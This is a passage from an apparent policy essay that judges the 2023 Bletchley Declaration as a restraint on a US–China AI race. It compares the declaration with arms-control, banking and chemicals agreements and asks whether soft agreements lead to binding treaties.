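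The Basel banking accords worked less well once compliance became harder to see. The 2004 version let large banks estimate their risks with their own models, and many had too little capital when the financial crisis came in 2008. The EU and Britain have since postponed parts of the latest version while waiting to see what the United States does, which looks a lot like a race to the bottom.

### The Bletchley Declaration as a restraint

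By these standards, the Bletchley Declaration is not a restraint. SALT II set limits on weapons that each side could check by satellite, and Basel I set a minimum capital ratio for banks that supervisors and investors could check. A government that kept either agreement had to give something up, and others could respond if it didn't. The Bletchley text names no model, weapon or amount of computing power that a government must give up, and no government is known to have cancelled a training run because of it.

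The non-binding Bletchley Declaration of 2023 could still have helped if the United States and China are in a stag hunt, where each would choose restraint if it expected the other to do the same. By signing, each publicly accepted that frontier AI might do catastrophic harm, which gave the other slightly more reason to expect caution. But the declaration required nothing of them, so a government that intended to race would have signed too. The two governments' actions since then are better evidence of their intentions, and the White House's promise to win a race for "global dominance" probably outweighs the declaration.

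A non-binding text could do more. For example, the United States and China could each announce, without a treaty, that it will carry out very large training runs only in declared data centres with an outside power meter, and that it will stop complying if the other stops. They would need to agree on what size counts as very large, have meters that both trust, and be fairly confident that the other has no hidden sites, and at present they have none of these.

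### Whether soft agreements lead to binding ones

Defenders of the Declaration can reply that it was only a beginning, since voluntary rules sometimes become binding. In 1989 two UN bodies introduced a voluntary procedure under which countries could refuse imports of dangerous chemicals and pesticides, and governments turned it into a binding treaty, the Rotterdam Convention, in 1998. The EU and California have likewise begun to require the safety frameworks that AI companies promised in Seoul.

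Critics object that a non-binding agreement can take the place of a binding one, because leaders get credit for acting and the pressure on them fades. At the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio, governments could not agree on a treaty to protect forests, so they adopted an explicitly non-legally binding statement of principles. There is still no global forest treaty, but the statement may not be the reason, since the governments that disagreed about a treaty in 1992 mostly continued to disagree.

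The 2023 Bletchley Declaration is unlikely to have displaced a treaty, because the realistic alternative was probably no joint text at all. But there is little sign that it will lead to one. Later summits dropped the plan for risk thresholds, the part most likely to become a binding limit. MacCarthy and Schonander recommend "parallel" action for the US and Chinese talks, which may build the trust both sides need to cooperate if the race is a stag hunt. If it is a prisoner's dilemma, they would be better informed but would keep racing.
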